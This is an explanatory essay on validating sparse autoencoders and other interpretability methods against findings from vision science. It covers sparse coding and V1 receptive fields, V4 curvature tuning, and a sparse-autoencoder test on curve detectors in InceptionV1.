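# Testing interpretability methods against established findings from human perception science

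## Why interpretability methods need known answers, and what perception science offers

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Much of their work is a search for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "curve bending to the left" in a network that processes images. The network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input, come without labels, so researchers use feature-discovery methods, which take the activations and return a list of candidate features.

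Checking such a list is hard because almost nobody has the true one, and researchers disagree about what its entries would be. Most current tools look for directions across many neurons, on the view that single neurons mix unrelated things. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues instead that most neurons are understandable as they are. Similarly, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The methods are also entering practical use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has turned towards present-day safety work, including finding out why a model behaves badly. Mistaken features would mislead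 such investigations.

One way to check an interpretability method is to test it against a known answer, meaning a finding that was established independently of the method and specifies what the method should return. Vision science has decades of findings about edges, curves, depth, colour and shape that could serve as known answers.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A widely used feature-discovery method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

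x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a direction in the space of activations, and fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of direction i for this input. The dictionary usually holds many times more directions than the activations have dimensions. Training pushes the sum towards x while keeping most of the fᵢ(x) at zero, either through a penalty on their total or through a hard limit on how many can be active together. One entry of the dictionary, with its activation on each input, is a latent. (Some papers call it a concept.)

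The SAE's design follows from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties, or features, than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and relying on only a few being present at a time. If this is right and the SAE finds those same directions, each latent corresponds to a feature. Researchers usually name a latent by looking for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. The SAE may find a direction the network doesn't use, or the name may not fit the direction.

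### Good reconstruction and convincing examples

A low reconstruction error means the sum is close to x. Its terms can still be the wrong ones, because different terms can have the same sum, as 7 + 5 and 9 + 3 both equal 12.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover known directions. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active in each sample on average, and trained four types of SAE on them. When some directions were common and others rare, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all from the most common ones, while TopK, which fixes the number of active latents for each sample, recovered 43%. In an easier version, with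 every direction equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. Another type, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance in that version but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

The same group then compared ordinary SAEs with constrained ones on activations from real language models, where the true directions are unknown. In each constrained SAE, some part stayed at or near its random starting values while the rest learned. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether editing latents changes the model as intended. Because the constrained SAEs still learned in part, ordinary SAEs may well have found some real features, but the scores are poor evidence of this when partly random SAEs do about as well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do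 Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, after running SAEs on language models with random weights.

Persuasive examples can mislead too. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, a vision model that learned from images paired with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. In CLIP they found a latent that was active on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, and inactive on Machu Picchu and the Argentine flag. They looked for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found a latent that also responded to Brazilian pictures. But the photographs that activated it most in ImageNet, a large standard image collection, were of lamps, so someone who looked only at the Brazilian pictures would have wrongly labelled it a Brazil feature.

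### Where known answers can come from

Korznikov's artificial activations are one source of known answers, because researchers plant the features and can then check whether the method recovers them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *SynthSAEBench* with 16,384 features, adding the correlations and hierarchies that real data would have, and no type of SAE they tried was perfect. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows theoretically that SAEs generally fail to recover all the planted features unless those features are extremely sparse, meaning very seldom active. Researchers can also build a whole network by hand, setting its weights so that it carries out a procedure they chose.

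In both cases the answer is certain, but the system is artificial. Planted features also favour the SAE, because the experimenter makes the activations by adding up a few directions, which is the structure an SAE assumes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their benchmark as a lower bound. Passing it doesn't guarantee that an SAE will work on a real model, but an SAE that fails it probably won't.

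Human labels can provide known answers without an artificial network. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) took SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 and matched their latents to attributes that people had marked in images, such as a bird's striped belly. They then made pairs of images that differed in one attribute to test whether the matched latents switched on or off with it. This approach is limited by the labels, because annotators mark only what they have a word for and a reason to notice. The labels also record what is in an image without showing how a visual system detects it from the pixels.

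Perception science can supply some of that account. Its findings apply to networks that learned from ordinary images, with no planted features or hand-set weights, and vision scientists reached them independently of SAEs and the other methods under test. Many of the findings are also quantitative, specifying how a response should change as a line tilts or a surface recedes, which is much more detail than a label gives. Like labels, they cannot be used to check a feature that no human has thought to study.

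### Findings about stimuli, behaviour and neurons

Perceptual findings differ in what they are about, and this affects what a feature-discovery method ought to return.

Some findings from perception science are facts about the stimulus. Railway tracks converge towards the horizon in a photograph because the image of an object shrinks as its distance grows. Vision scientists call this kind of image information a cue, meaning something from which a viewer can infer a property such as depth. The geometry is the same for any viewer, human or artificial, so a network could use the cue. But it may not, because the same photograph may contain other depth cues, such as shading or objects of familiar size, and a network that relies on those does not need a perspective feature.

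Other findings concern behaviour. A well-known one is that people classify objects by shape more than by texture, though researchers now dispute how far this holds. The evidence comes from psychophysics, which measures how perception changes when an experimenter varies a stimulus in a controlled way. Behaviour is only limited evidence of how a system works inside, since two systems can give the same answers by different means, but researchers can often give a network the same test that people took.

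Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, showed how to do so with the Thatcher effect. If the eyes and mouth in a photograph of a face are upside down, the face looks grotesque, but only while the face as a whole is upright. In terms of distances, the normal and altered faces are further apart when upright than when inverted. Jacob and colleagues took the distances between a network's activations for such pairs and computed

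(d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

which is positive for people. A network trained to recognise faces had a clearly positive value up to its last layers. A network of similar design, trained to classify objects, had a positive value in some intermediate layers and a slightly negative one at the end. Two networks built to nearly the same plan thus differed on a textbook finding because of what they had learned from.

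Interpretability researchers also use psychophysics for a different purpose, to score how understandable a unit is. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which people see nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely do, then pick which of two new images activates it strongly. The paper also defines a feature by what humans can discern. This definition is practical, but it comes close to treating "interpretable" and "real" as the same thing, and a good score shows only that people can predict which images activate the unit strongly.

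The remaining findings are about single neurons. A visual neuron's receptive field is the region of the view it responds to, together with the pattern it responds to there. Units in a network also have receptive fields. A tuning curve plots the response against one parameter of the stimulus, such as the tilt of a line. The curve for a neuron tuned to vertical lines peaks at vertical and falls away on either side. In 1959, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported neurons selective for the orientation of lines in the early visual area now called V1. Later researchers found neurons tuned to curvature in V4, an intermediate area.

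Single-neuron findings are the most similar to what an SAE returns, because a researcher can plot a latent's activation against tilt or curvature as they would a neuron's response. Applying these findings to a network also requires the strongest assumptions, namely that the network solves a problem similar to the animal's and divides the work among its parts in a similar way.

### The shared-property assumption

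Researchers who expect a method to find a property in a network because experiments found it in humans or animals are assuming that the network has that property too. This is the shared-property assumption. For example, a researcher might expect an SAE to return a curvature feature because monkeys have curvature neurons. If the network doesn't represent curvature, an SAE that returns no such feature has given the correct result.

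Vision networks fairly often lack properties known from psychology and neuroscience. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, tested 32 networks for some 15 such properties. The networks had about seven on average, or half; none had more than ten, and one had only four. All the networks confused left-right mirror images more than up-down ones, as people do. Hardly any were more sensitive to changes in three-dimensional shape than to equivalent flat changes. Weber's law, by which perceived differences depend on relative rather than absolute change, held in many convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small local filters. It failed in every vision transformer trained on the usual object photographs but held in transformers trained on scenes or faces.

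More accurate networks have not made the assumption safer. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared networks with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late visual area. Up to roughly 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks also predicted the neurons' responses better. Above that, more accurate networks predicted them worse. Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks have learned strategies that primates don't use, and they show some that rely on backgrounds and even watermarks.

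Behavioural comparisons of current models suggest the same. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on object silhouettes that ten people had already classified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. The study also measured whether each model erred on the same images as the people did, beyond what its accuracy alone would produce. By this measure, only four of the 34 agreed with people as well as people agree with one another.

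The answer can also depend on the measure. Masked autoencoders are networks that learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) reports that they are strongly sensitive to the overall arrangement of a picture, in line with the Gestalt principles by which people see parts as wholes. In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, the two encoders trained on masked images agreed least with human errors of any encoder. Both results can be right, because a network can be sensitive to global form and still fail on different pictures from the ones people get wrong. "Human-like shape perception" is therefore too vague to serve as a known answer until someone specifies the measure.

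### What a miss and a match are worth

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the network has the property with probability 0.6, that the method finds a property 80% of the time when it is present, and that it reports one 30% of the time when it is absent. Out of 100 such tests, the expected results are:

| | Method reports the property | Method returns nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
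| Network has the property | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Network lacks the property | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Forty tests are misses. In 28 of them (70%), the property was absent and the method correctly returned nothing, so a researcher who counted every miss against the method would usually be wrong. If the probability that the property is present were 0.5, about the average among Rajesh's networks, the share of misses where it is absent would rise to 78%. If a separate experiment had first shown the property to be present with probability 0.95, that share would fall to about 16%, and a miss would be real evidence against the method.

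Now suppose a network does have the property, and the method is as likely to be sound as not. If a sound method would produce a match with probability 0.8, how much a match should count depends on how often an unsound method would also produce one. If that probability is 0.6, Bayes' rule raises confidence in the method only from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.57. If it is 0.1, confidence rises to 0.89. Even seven independent matches at 0.6 would leave less confidence than a single match at 0.1.

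A loose prediction, such as that some latents will respond to edges, is probably nearer the 0.6 end, and some brain-like features appear by chance even in untrained networks. A tuning curve with a particular peak and width is much harder to match by chance. Researchers can estimate the figure by running the same analysis on an untrained network or a random dictionary as a baseline. In their label test, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE, because a larger dictionary has more latents to choose from and so produces more chance matches.

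## Sparse coding and the edge detectors of visual cortex

Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse coding, a method that vision researchers developed in the 1990s to explain why neurons in V1 respond to edges. Sparse coding learns a dictionary of patterns from photographs, and its developers judged it by whether those patterns resembled the receptive fields physiologists had measured in animals.

### Simple cells and the Gabor function

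Hubel and Wiesel divided the neurons they found in V1 into simple and complex cells. A simple cell's receptive field consists of strips lying side by side. Light on an "on" strip raises the cell's firing rate, and light on an "off" strip lowers it. A bar of light that lines up with an "on" strip excites the cell strongly, while a bar at the wrong tilt crosses strips of both kinds and the effects largely cancel. They classed all the other cells as complex, as Ringach (2004) recounts in a review. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell gets its strips by adding up inputs whose small receptive fields lie in a row, and that a complex cell adds up the outputs of simple cells with the same preferred tilt at slightly different positions.

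The usual mathematical description of a simple cell's receptive field is the Gabor function, a wave that fades out away from its centre:

h(x, y) = A · exp(−x²/2σ_x² − y²/2σ_y²) · cos(2πkx + φ)

Here x runs across the strips and y along them. The cosine makes the strips alternate between "on" and "off", with k cycles per degree of visual angle. The exponential is a bell-shaped window of width σ_x and length σ_y, and A sets the overall strength. The phase φ determines the symmetry. At φ = 0 the middle strip has equal flanks, which suits a thin line, and at φ = π/2 an "on" strip lies next to an "off" strip, which suits an edge.

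A Gabor function of this kind has three properties that vision scientists wanted to explain. It is localized (it covers a small part of the view), oriented, and bandpass (it responds to detail within a limited range of coarseness).

### How Olshausen and Field's method works

Several groups had tried to get such receptive fields by training algorithms on natural images, but none had produced a full set with all three properties. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives patterns that spread over the whole image patch. It gives the same patterns for images whose phases have been scrambled, which destroys edges, so the patterns cannot depend on the edges.

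In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried a different objective. They assumed that an image patch I is roughly a sum of dictionary patterns dᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, and that any one patch needs only a few of them. Leaving out a scaling constant, their algorithm minimises

E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pixels. This first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients, and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose S(a) = |a|, one of three penalties they tried. Coefficients of 1 and 0 then cost 1 in total, while 0.71 and 0.71, which have the same sum of squares, cost 1.42. The penalty log(1 + a²), which they used for their main result, also makes the uneven pair cheaper. All three gave similar patterns.

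Training alternates between the coefficients and the dictionary:

1. The dictionary starts as random patterns.
2. For each image patch, the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and finds the coefficients that minimise E.
3. It then changes each pattern slightly to reduce the error that remains. The change to dᵢ is proportional to aᵢ times the part of the patch that the sum missed, averaged over 100 patches.
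4. It rescales the patterns. Without this step, large patterns with tiny coefficients would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser.
5. It repeats the procedure with new patches until the dictionary stops changing.

Olshausen and Field filtered ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest so that coarse structure did not dominate the error, then took patches of 16 × 16 pixels from them. The dictionary of 192 patterns settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. Nearly all the patterns were localized, oriented and bandpass, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales.

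The numbers matched less closely. The patterns had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 for simple cells. Olshausen and Field called this reasonably similar.

They had also tested the algorithm on planted features, as Korznikov and colleagues did with SAEs thirty years later. Each artificial image combined a few single pixels, gratings, or overlapping Gabor functions, and the algorithm recovered the components in all three cases. These tests are better evidence that the algorithm works than the resemblance to V1, but only for data that really are sums of a few components.

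### From image patches to network activations

An SAE solves nearly the same problem with a network's activations in place of image patches, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as a modern algorithm for sparse dictionary learning. The main difference is how it finds the coefficients. Sparse coding runs a separate optimisation for every input, which becomes too slow for the activations of a large language model. An SAE instead trains an encoder that computes the coefficients in one pass, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) explains. The encoder may return a worse sparse code than the optimisation would, and researchers call this difference the amortization gap. An SAE's coefficients are also never negative, whereas Olshausen and Field's could be.

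Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied overcomplete dictionaries, which have more patterns than the input has dimensions. Many different sums of these patterns can reproduce the same patch, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is used.

Sparse dictionary learning has changed more in purpose than in mathematics. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on SAEs in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, notes in a footnote that the method began as a model of biological neurons, in which the neurons represented the sparse factors behind natural images. Olshausen and Field ran their algorithm on photographs, not neural recordings, and compared the resulting dictionary with neurons to test a theory of why V1 is the way it is. A researcher who runs an SAE on a vision model wants to know what that model represents. The dictionary's resemblance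 to V1 shows that the method can find structure in images that a visual system also uses. It doesn't show that the method could recover what V1 represents from V1's activity, which would be a closer parallel to running an SAE on a model.

### Other methods give similar filters

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for coefficients that are as statistically independent as possible. Applied to natural images, it produces filters very like those of sparse coding. Rehn and Sommer (2007) explain this similarity in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*. A mixture of independent signals tends to have a distribution closer to a bell curve than the signals do, so ICA searches for components whose distributions are as far from one as possible. In practice, these distributions usually have a sharp peak at zero and occasional large values, which is close to what Olshausen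 and Field meant by sparse.

Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) shows that sparse coding, ICA and several models of plastic neural networks can all be rewritten as nonlinear versions of this rule, and that a broad class of such rules produces oriented receptive fields when applied to natural images. Rehn and Sommer list other objectives that also produce them, including one that favors features that change slowly over time. Even some untrained networks contain units with a preferred orientation.

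Principal component analysis fails to produce filters that are both oriented and localized, which is evidence against it as a model of visual cortex. But such filters are little evidence about which of the successful methods is right, because any of them was likely to match the cortex. Olshausen and Field wrote that their result should not be surprising, since natural images contain localized, oriented structure.

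Physiologists can also measure whether V1 uses a sparse code, without looking at filter shapes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) imaged a large population of neurons while monkeys viewed natural images and found that the responses were very sparse (*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*). This supports the theory more directly than the filters do, though it cannot show that a particular algorithm recovers the right dictionary.

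### Ringach's measurements

A stricter comparison needs a measured distribution of receptive fields, which the neurophysiologist Dario Ringach provided in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields* (2002). He showed macaque monkeys a rapid sequence of gratings with random tilts, spacings and phases, then reconstructed each cell's receptive field by correlating its spikes with the gratings that came before them. Eye movements of a thirtieth of a degree would have spoiled the estimate, so he kept only 70 of 107 measurements.

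He fitted a Gabor function to each field and computed two numbers, n_x = kσ_x and n_y = kσ_y. These give the width and length of the window in units of the wave's period, and they don't depend on the field's position, tilt or overall size. Round, blob-like fields have values near zero, and fields with many strips have a large n_x.

To treat the theories fairly, Ringach compared the neurons with the receptive fields of the model units rather than with the dictionary patterns. A unit's receptive field can differ from its pattern because, when patterns overlap, its coefficient also depends on the other active patterns. For sparse coding, he used receptive fields that Olshausen had obtained by simulating a mapping experiment on the trained network.

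Both theories produced receptive fields with more strips than those of the monkeys' cells. Almost all the ICA filters had the same shape, differing only in position, orientation and size. Both theories produced few or no blob-like fields with weak orientation selectivity, which are common in monkey V1. Sparse coding did reproduce one detail, the tendency of sharply tuned cells to have edge-like fields with odd symmetry.

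The 1996 averages arguably already showed the excess of strips. For a Gabor function, a bandwidth of 1.5 octaves at half height corresponds to an n_x of about 0.39, and 1.1 octaves to about 0.52, so the learned patterns fit more of the wave into each window.

Ringach did not conclude that the theories were wrong, because the predicted shapes depend on how researchers preprocess the images, which images they choose and which algorithm they run, and nobody had explored these choices thoroughly. V1 might also serve some purpose other than reconstructing the image. He published his measurements as a benchmark for later models.

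### Rehn and Sommer's reply

Rehn and Sommer suspected that the form of sparsity was the problem. Olshausen and Field's penalty is "soft": it grows with the size of each coefficient, so many small coefficients can remain. Rehn and Sommer replaced it with a "hard" penalty, a fixed amount θ for every active unit, however strongly it responds. Let E be half the squared error plus these penalties. If patterns have unit length, a unit with activity a can reduce the error term by at most a²/2, so activating it lowers E only if a²/2 exceeds θ. Activities between zero and √(2θ) should therefore disappear, and the trained network did show a gap of about that size.

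Finding the best small set of active units is a hard combinatorial problem, which Rehn and Sommer solved approximately with a network of interacting units. They trained this hard-sparse network on 16 × 16 patches, with three times as many units as input dimensions, and compared it with Olshausen and Field's model and with 146 measured monkey cells supplied by Ringach. The hard-sparse network produced blobs, edge detectors and fields with many strips, in proportions close to those in the monkey cells, while Olshausen and Field's model produced mainly edge detectors. Rehn and Sommer's explanation is that when fewer units are active on each patch, each unit learns from a smaller and more select group of patches.

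They set θ by trying values across several orders of magnitude and keeping, for each model, the value that produced receptive fields closest to the biological data. The close match is therefore partly a result of fitting. The comparison between the two models is more trustworthy, because the older model was tuned the same way and still failed.

SAE designers face a similar choice between a soft penalty on total activation and a hard limit on the number of active latents. A hard limit evidently isn't enough by itself, because TopK and BatchTopK both have one but performed very differently in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

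Researchers still use Ringach's two numbers. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, a 2025 paper on a spiking-network model of V1, plots them for 369 of the model's 400 excitatory neurons beside data from cats and macaques. But the measured distribution may depend on the species or the stimuli. In 2024, *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* reported on cat neurons tested with natural images. The broadly tuned cells resembled Ringach's, but the others were more scattered, and few or none had values as large as the highest in the macaque.

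### V1 neurons that prefer corners and curves

Recordings with richer stimuli have cast doubt on an assumption behind all of these comparisons, that a Gabor function is a good summary of a V1 neuron. In *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2018) imaged neurons in the upper layers of V1 in two awake macaques while showing them up to 9,500 patterns, including bars, gratings, corners, curves and crosses. Of the nearly 1,600 neurons they analysed, 44% of those in one monkey and 51% of those in the other preferred complex patterns, by the strict criterion that no bar, edge or grating produced more than half of a neuron's maximum response. Neurons selective for curves responded more than four times as strongly to their best curve as to their best bar or grating.

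Earlier physiologists could easily have missed this preference for complex patterns. More than 70% of the neurons that had it were also tuned to orientation, so an experimenter who showed them only bars and gratings would have recorded an ordinary tuning curve. Some neurons hardly respond to anything except their preferred pattern, and neurons in the upper layers are so densely packed that they are hard to isolate with an electrode. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) later found many macaque V1 neurons that have no orientation tuning but respond strongly to plaids (two gratings laid across each other).

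The departure from the Gabor model is clearer in mice. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues recorded neurons' responses to 5,000 natural images and trained a network to predict them. They used the network to compute the image that should excite each neuron most, then showed these images to the same mice. Many of the computed images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. Of 150 neurons tested, 131 responded more strongly to their computed image than to the best Gabor pattern. Some of the same researchers have since described mouse V1 neurons with two-part receptive fields.

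*Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* (Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the preferred orientation of a mouse neuron can vary by up to 90° from one part of its receptive field to another. The same study computed the most exciting images for macaque V1 neurons and found that most looked like Gabor functions, which conflicts with the results from Tang's group. The two groups might disagree because they sampled different neurons, or because one used computed images and the other a fixed set of shapes. Until the disagreement is resolved, "V1 neurons are Gabor filters" is too simple to use as a known answer for macaques, and it is a poor one for mice.

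Sparse coding can also match the newer findings. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, 2021) points out that the method gives mostly Gabor-like patterns when the dictionary is no larger than the number of pixels. It also gives corners, curves and crosses when the dictionary is larger or the same patterns can appear at every position. A researcher can therefore match either the older or the newer findings by changing the dictionary's size, which makes either match less impressive.

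Wu and colleagues also ran a test that is harder to pass by adjusting a setting. They learned a set of patterns from natural photographs, without using any neural data, and used those patterns to build models that predict the responses Tang's group had recorded. These models predicted the responses better than models built on Gabor filters, and the advantage was larger for neurons that preferred complex patterns.

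## Curve detectors as a test of sparse autoencoders

Some V1 neurons prefer curves to straight lines, but physiologists have described curvature tuning in more detail in V4, where many neurons respond to a particular bend at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Interpretability researchers can draw curves and measure a network's responses, much as physiologists do with neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) uses this method to test SAEs on an image classifier.

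### Curvature tuning in V4

In 2001 the neurophysiologists Pasupathy and Connor published recordings of 109 V4 neurons in awake macaques. The animals saw 362 simple images, made from 51 closed shapes at up to eight rotations each. To describe the responses, Pasupathy and Connor treated each outline as a list of boundary pieces. Piece j has a curvature cⱼ, which runs from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp point, and an angular position aⱼ, the direction in which it lies from the shape's centre. Their angular position and curvature (APC) model predicts the response

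R = k · maxⱼ [ exp(−(cⱼ − μ_c)²/2σ_c²) · exp(−(aⱼ − μ_a)²/2σ_a²) ]

Here μ_c and μ_a are the neuron's preferred curvature and position, σ_c and σ_a set how quickly the response falls away from them, and k is a scale factor. Because the model takes a maximum, only the best-matching piece of the outline affects the predicted response. For one neuron the best fit was a sharp point (μ_c = 1) directly to the left (μ_a = 180°), and the eight shapes that drew its strongest responses all had such a point. The median correlation between model and neuron was 0.48, so the model leaves much of the typical neuron's behaviour unexplained, partly because neurons are noisy.

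V4 neurons also tend to keep their preferences when a shape moves to another part of the receptive field. Physiologists call this translation invariance.

### The same shapes shown to AlexNet

In 2018 Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed the 362 shapes to AlexNet, an early convolutional network that learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Most of its 1.5 million units are copies of one another at different image positions, which left 22,096 distinct units to study. The researchers fitted the APC model to each unit that responded to enough of the shapes. They also moved the shapes around and computed

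TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ)

where pᵢ lists the unit's responses to all the shapes at position i, and the sums run over pairs of positions. A value of 1 means that the unit has the same preferences everywhere, and 0 that its preferences at different positions are unrelated. For comparison they had 39 V4 neurons from a later experiment.

Many units in the trained AlexNet fitted the APC model about as well as V4 neurons did. Fits were weaker in an untrained copy, where only 14% of units had a correlation with the model above 0.5 and none reached the top of the V4 range. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations were below 0.07, so the model does not fit arbitrary responses well.

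The second measure removed many candidates. One unit in the second layer correlated at 0.78 with an APC model that preferred a sharp point at the upper left. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded strongly, but to a different set of shapes. Its responses to photographs showed that it was detecting lines at one tilt, regardless of their source. Only the last four of the eight layers had a median invariance close to or above V4's.

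The last three layers had a different weakness. Their most V4-like units responded several times more strongly to the best photographs than to the best shapes (more than eight times in the final layer), so outline was probably only one of several properties they responded to. Pospisil's team found the best candidates in the third to fifth layers. One unit there responded to the lower borders of light objects, especially dog paws.

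The paper gives distributions of these scores but no count of V4-like units. Pospisil and colleagues wrote in their published reply to the reviewers that only a minority of units were V4-like when they considered curvature, invariance and photographs together.

The reviewers thought the analysis was solid but questioned whether anyone had learned anything from it. They argued that convolutional networks are invariant to position by design, but the untrained copy had the same design and much lower invariance. They also argued that similar tuning was to be expected because both systems are hierarchies shaped by natural images. The researchers replied that their monkeys had grown up in an animal colony and had probably never seen most of the things in ImageNet. They added that if the network had lacked a V4 property, critics could have called that unsurprising too, given how different the two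 systems are.

If the reviewers were right that every well-trained vision network must develop curvature tuning, the shared-property assumption is safe for curves, which would help anyone looking for known answers. But the researchers' last point is fair, and it is better to measure the property in the network than to argue about whether it had to be there. Pospisil's team did that for AlexNet, and other researchers had already done something similar for InceptionV1, the network in Gorton's test.

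### Curve neurons in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014, also trained on ImageNet, that early interpretability researchers used as their standard subject. In a long 2020 study in the online journal Distill, Cammarata and colleagues examined ten neurons in mixed3b, one of the network's early layers, and argued that each detects curves of a particular orientation.

Part of the evidence came from feature visualization, which adjusts an image's pixels to maximize a neuron's activation. It produced a curve every time, even when the team also optimized for variety among the images. This is evidence that curves themselves activate the neuron, rather than something that accompanies them in photographs.

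An image that maximises activation may be unlike the neuron's usual inputs, so the team also looked at dataset examples, which are ordinary images sampled across the whole range of activation. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing how strongly they had activated the neuron. The strong activations came from curves. Weak activations are far more common, and many of those images had no curve Cammarata could see. When the team weighted each image by its contribution to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the total. Some of the rest were mislabelled, because closer analysis revealed faint curves Cammarata had missed.

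For the third kind of evidence, the team borrowed a method from visual neuroscience and drew artificial curves of varying orientation and radius. They measured each response in standard deviations above the neuron's average on ordinary images, and some simple drawings produced responses of 24 standard deviations. Each neuron's tuning curve peaked around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose. The team plotted all ten neurons around a circle, where direction showed the orientation of the curve and distance from the centre showed activation. This radial tuning curve had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Some other neurons, which the team called double curve detectors, respond to curves in two very different orientations and partly fill the gaps.

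These neurons differ from those in V4. They respond to arcs with a wide range of radii, respond a little even to straight edges, and are largely unaffected by colour and brightness. An arc that bulges upwards may be the top of a ball or the edge of a notch in the underside of a box. In the APC model, the first is a bump above the centre and the second is a dent below it, so a V4 neuron that responds most strongly to one need not respond to the other. A neuron whose response doesn't depend on which side of the arc is brighter could easily respond to both.

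### Gorton's test

Gorton trained SAEs on the first five layers that earlier researchers had studied, through mixed3b. The dictionaries had twice as many latents as input dimensions in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in the last two. Training used 5 billion activations, counting repeats, from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to their activation strength.

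Gorton examined the curve latents in mixed3b by drawing curves as the 2020 team had and making the same radial plots, again in standard deviations. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others peaked at orientations where no neuron did, and these are the "missing" curve detectors in the paper's title.

The SAEs also separated features that some neurons had seemed to mix. Earlier researchers could not classify one neuron in the second layer, and the SAE split it into latents for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor-like patterns. Another neuron, in mixed3b, responded to boundaries, but more strongly to those with fur on one side. The SAE split it into a general boundary latent and a fur-boundary latent with the same orientation.

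The most informative case is a double curve neuron, number 359 in mixed3b. If the neuron represents two curve features in superposition, an SAE should separate them. The three latents with the largest weights on this neuron were a left curve, a right curve and a double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve latent was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double curve latent's maximum activation fell while those of the two single-curve latents grew. A heavier penalty tends to shrink activations in general, but that would not explain the growth in the single-curve latents.

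### What a latent in a gap shows

The known answer that the SAE appears to have recovered came mostly from studying InceptionV1 itself. The 2020 team had found curve neurons at most orientations, and by symmetry, a network that needs to detect curves at most orientations probably needs to detect them at the others. The idea of testing with drawn shapes came from the monkey experiments, but those experiments did not establish which orientations InceptionV1 should cover.

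Symmetry is a reasonable guide in early layers, but photographs are not symmetrical, because most objects have a top and a bottom. In the last layers of AlexNet, many of the units that Pospisil and colleagues found most V4-like preferred rounded tops or pairs of upward points, like a wolf's ears. A network can therefore have real gaps in the orientations it covers.

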